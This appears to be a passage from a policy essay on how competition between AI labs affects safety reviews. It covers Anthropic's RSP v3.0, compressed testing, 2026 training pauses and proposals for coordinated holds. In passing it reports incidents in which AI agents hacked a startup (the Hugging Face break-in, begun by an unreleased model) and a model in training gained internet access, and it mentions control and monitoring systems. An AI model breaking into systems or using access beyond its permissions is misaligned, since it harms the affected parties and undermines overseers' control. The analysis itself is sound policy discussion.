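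Version 3.0 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust an approval power, which the 2024 rules had not. If an argument about rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trustees must approve the Risk Report that makes the argument. This is a real check on using rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model, and management presumably judges whether the argument played a "major role".

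thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that it had made publicly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, began with a similar reaction but ended up more favourable. They point out that the old policy already had an "escape clause" in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest rule to one that the company would break. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force it to stop.

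They still see a loss, because a pause by a leading company would have shown the public and governments that the danger was serious. If the company reports that the risk is unacceptable but keeps selling the model, the report won't have the same effect. Other developers may also copy the weaker promise and leave out the new reports.

The most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could require its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Competition may explain why a company will not build a very expensive security system on its own, but it is a poor reason to skip a board vote that might take a few days.

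### Less time to look

Competition also reduces the time reviewers get before a launch. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week, though the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had days to run evaluations that once took months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

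The Preparedness Framework, which came out the same month, supports both versions. OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that suited the faster pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automation saves time on questions that somebody has already thought of. It helps much less with unexpected behaviour in long sessions, which Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed.

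Some studies take longer than a model stays current. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and wrote that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In October 2024 it had raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The change made sense for the testers, but it also lets a model improve for longer between full assessments.

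Since August 2026, OpenAI has described a slower process. It temporarily slowed its testing after the Hugging Face break-in while it added stricter controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said teams whose training runs fell short of the new requirements would have to stop until they complied, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

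OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for any internal research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

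These rules are more demanding than the ones the company had in 2025, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But they do not appear to set a minimum review time, which the 2025 framework also lacked, and review time is what a company is most likely to cut when a rival launches a model.

### Companies that waited anyway

In 2026 developers held back models and training runs several times while their rivals kept going. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. After a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.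 OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations in the spring and announced a six-week delay at the end of November.

So the strongest version of the argument from competition, that no company can survive delaying a release, is wrong. If a manager tells a review panel that a two-week delay would be ruinous, the panel can cite OpenAI's delay over the summer as a counterexample.

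However, the holds of eleven days, two weeks and six weeks were all shorter than the median lead of seven weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses also followed security incidents, when customers and officials would have been alarmed if the company had carried on as usual. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence because, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the decision was independent of any security incident. InfoCom describes it as a delay in starting to train new models, so any resulting disadvantage may not become visible until well into 2027.

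### Waiting together

If competition makes a hold less valuable, the obvious remedy is for competitors to hold at the same time. Calls for this grew during 2026, including an open letter in July titled *Pacing the Frontier* and the September post in which Amodei proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other labs on standards "with or without government support" and press for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

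Calder's sum shows what an agreement could achieve. If every American developer observed the same hold, L would become the time until somebody outside the agreement caught up, rather than the time until the next American launch. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. A common hold of six weeks would then be worth 6 + s instead of s, and even a 12-week hold would be worth 12 + s.

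American companies' lead over Chinese developers would not last through repeated pauses in training, because the Chinese developers would keep working. A shared hold on releases would erode less of that lead, since American companies could keep training, but it would do nothing about dangerous models inside the companies. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

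An agreement also needs a trigger that everyone measures the same way. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under their plan, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set capability level. According to InfoCom, they argued that common standards would let companies keep developing without disadvantaging the more careful ones.

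They suggested basing the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits. It is a useful start, but a company that wanted to avoid a hold could dispute the measurement for longer than the hold would last.

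Companies would also need to know whether their rivals were really waiting. OpenAI complained that it had made costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Outside evaluators who worked inside several companies could check that each was keeping to the agreement, and could do so without passing on its secrets. Current arrangements are too limited for such checks. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and thezvi argues that the access OpenAI has given its four assessors falls short of what Altman pledged in September.

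The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, is another obstacle. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to keep new products off the market until a certain date could count as one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. Companies would run less legal risk if they agreed on how to test a model and then each decided separately when its own model was ready. They could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, or Congress could pass an exemption.

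A law requiring every developer to wait would remove most of the antitrust problem and much of the competitive disadvantage, but the federal government doesn't want one. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration fears losing ground to China. Given Epoch's figures, that fear is a weak objection to an occasional six-week hold but a much stronger one to a year-long pause.

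Even without the federal government's help, companies can adopt the same published tests and promise to hold back any model that fails them. The planned standards authority could write the tests, and the outside auditors that the White House Accord requires could check the results. A developer that refused to join could still launch first, but its customers could see which tests it had declined.
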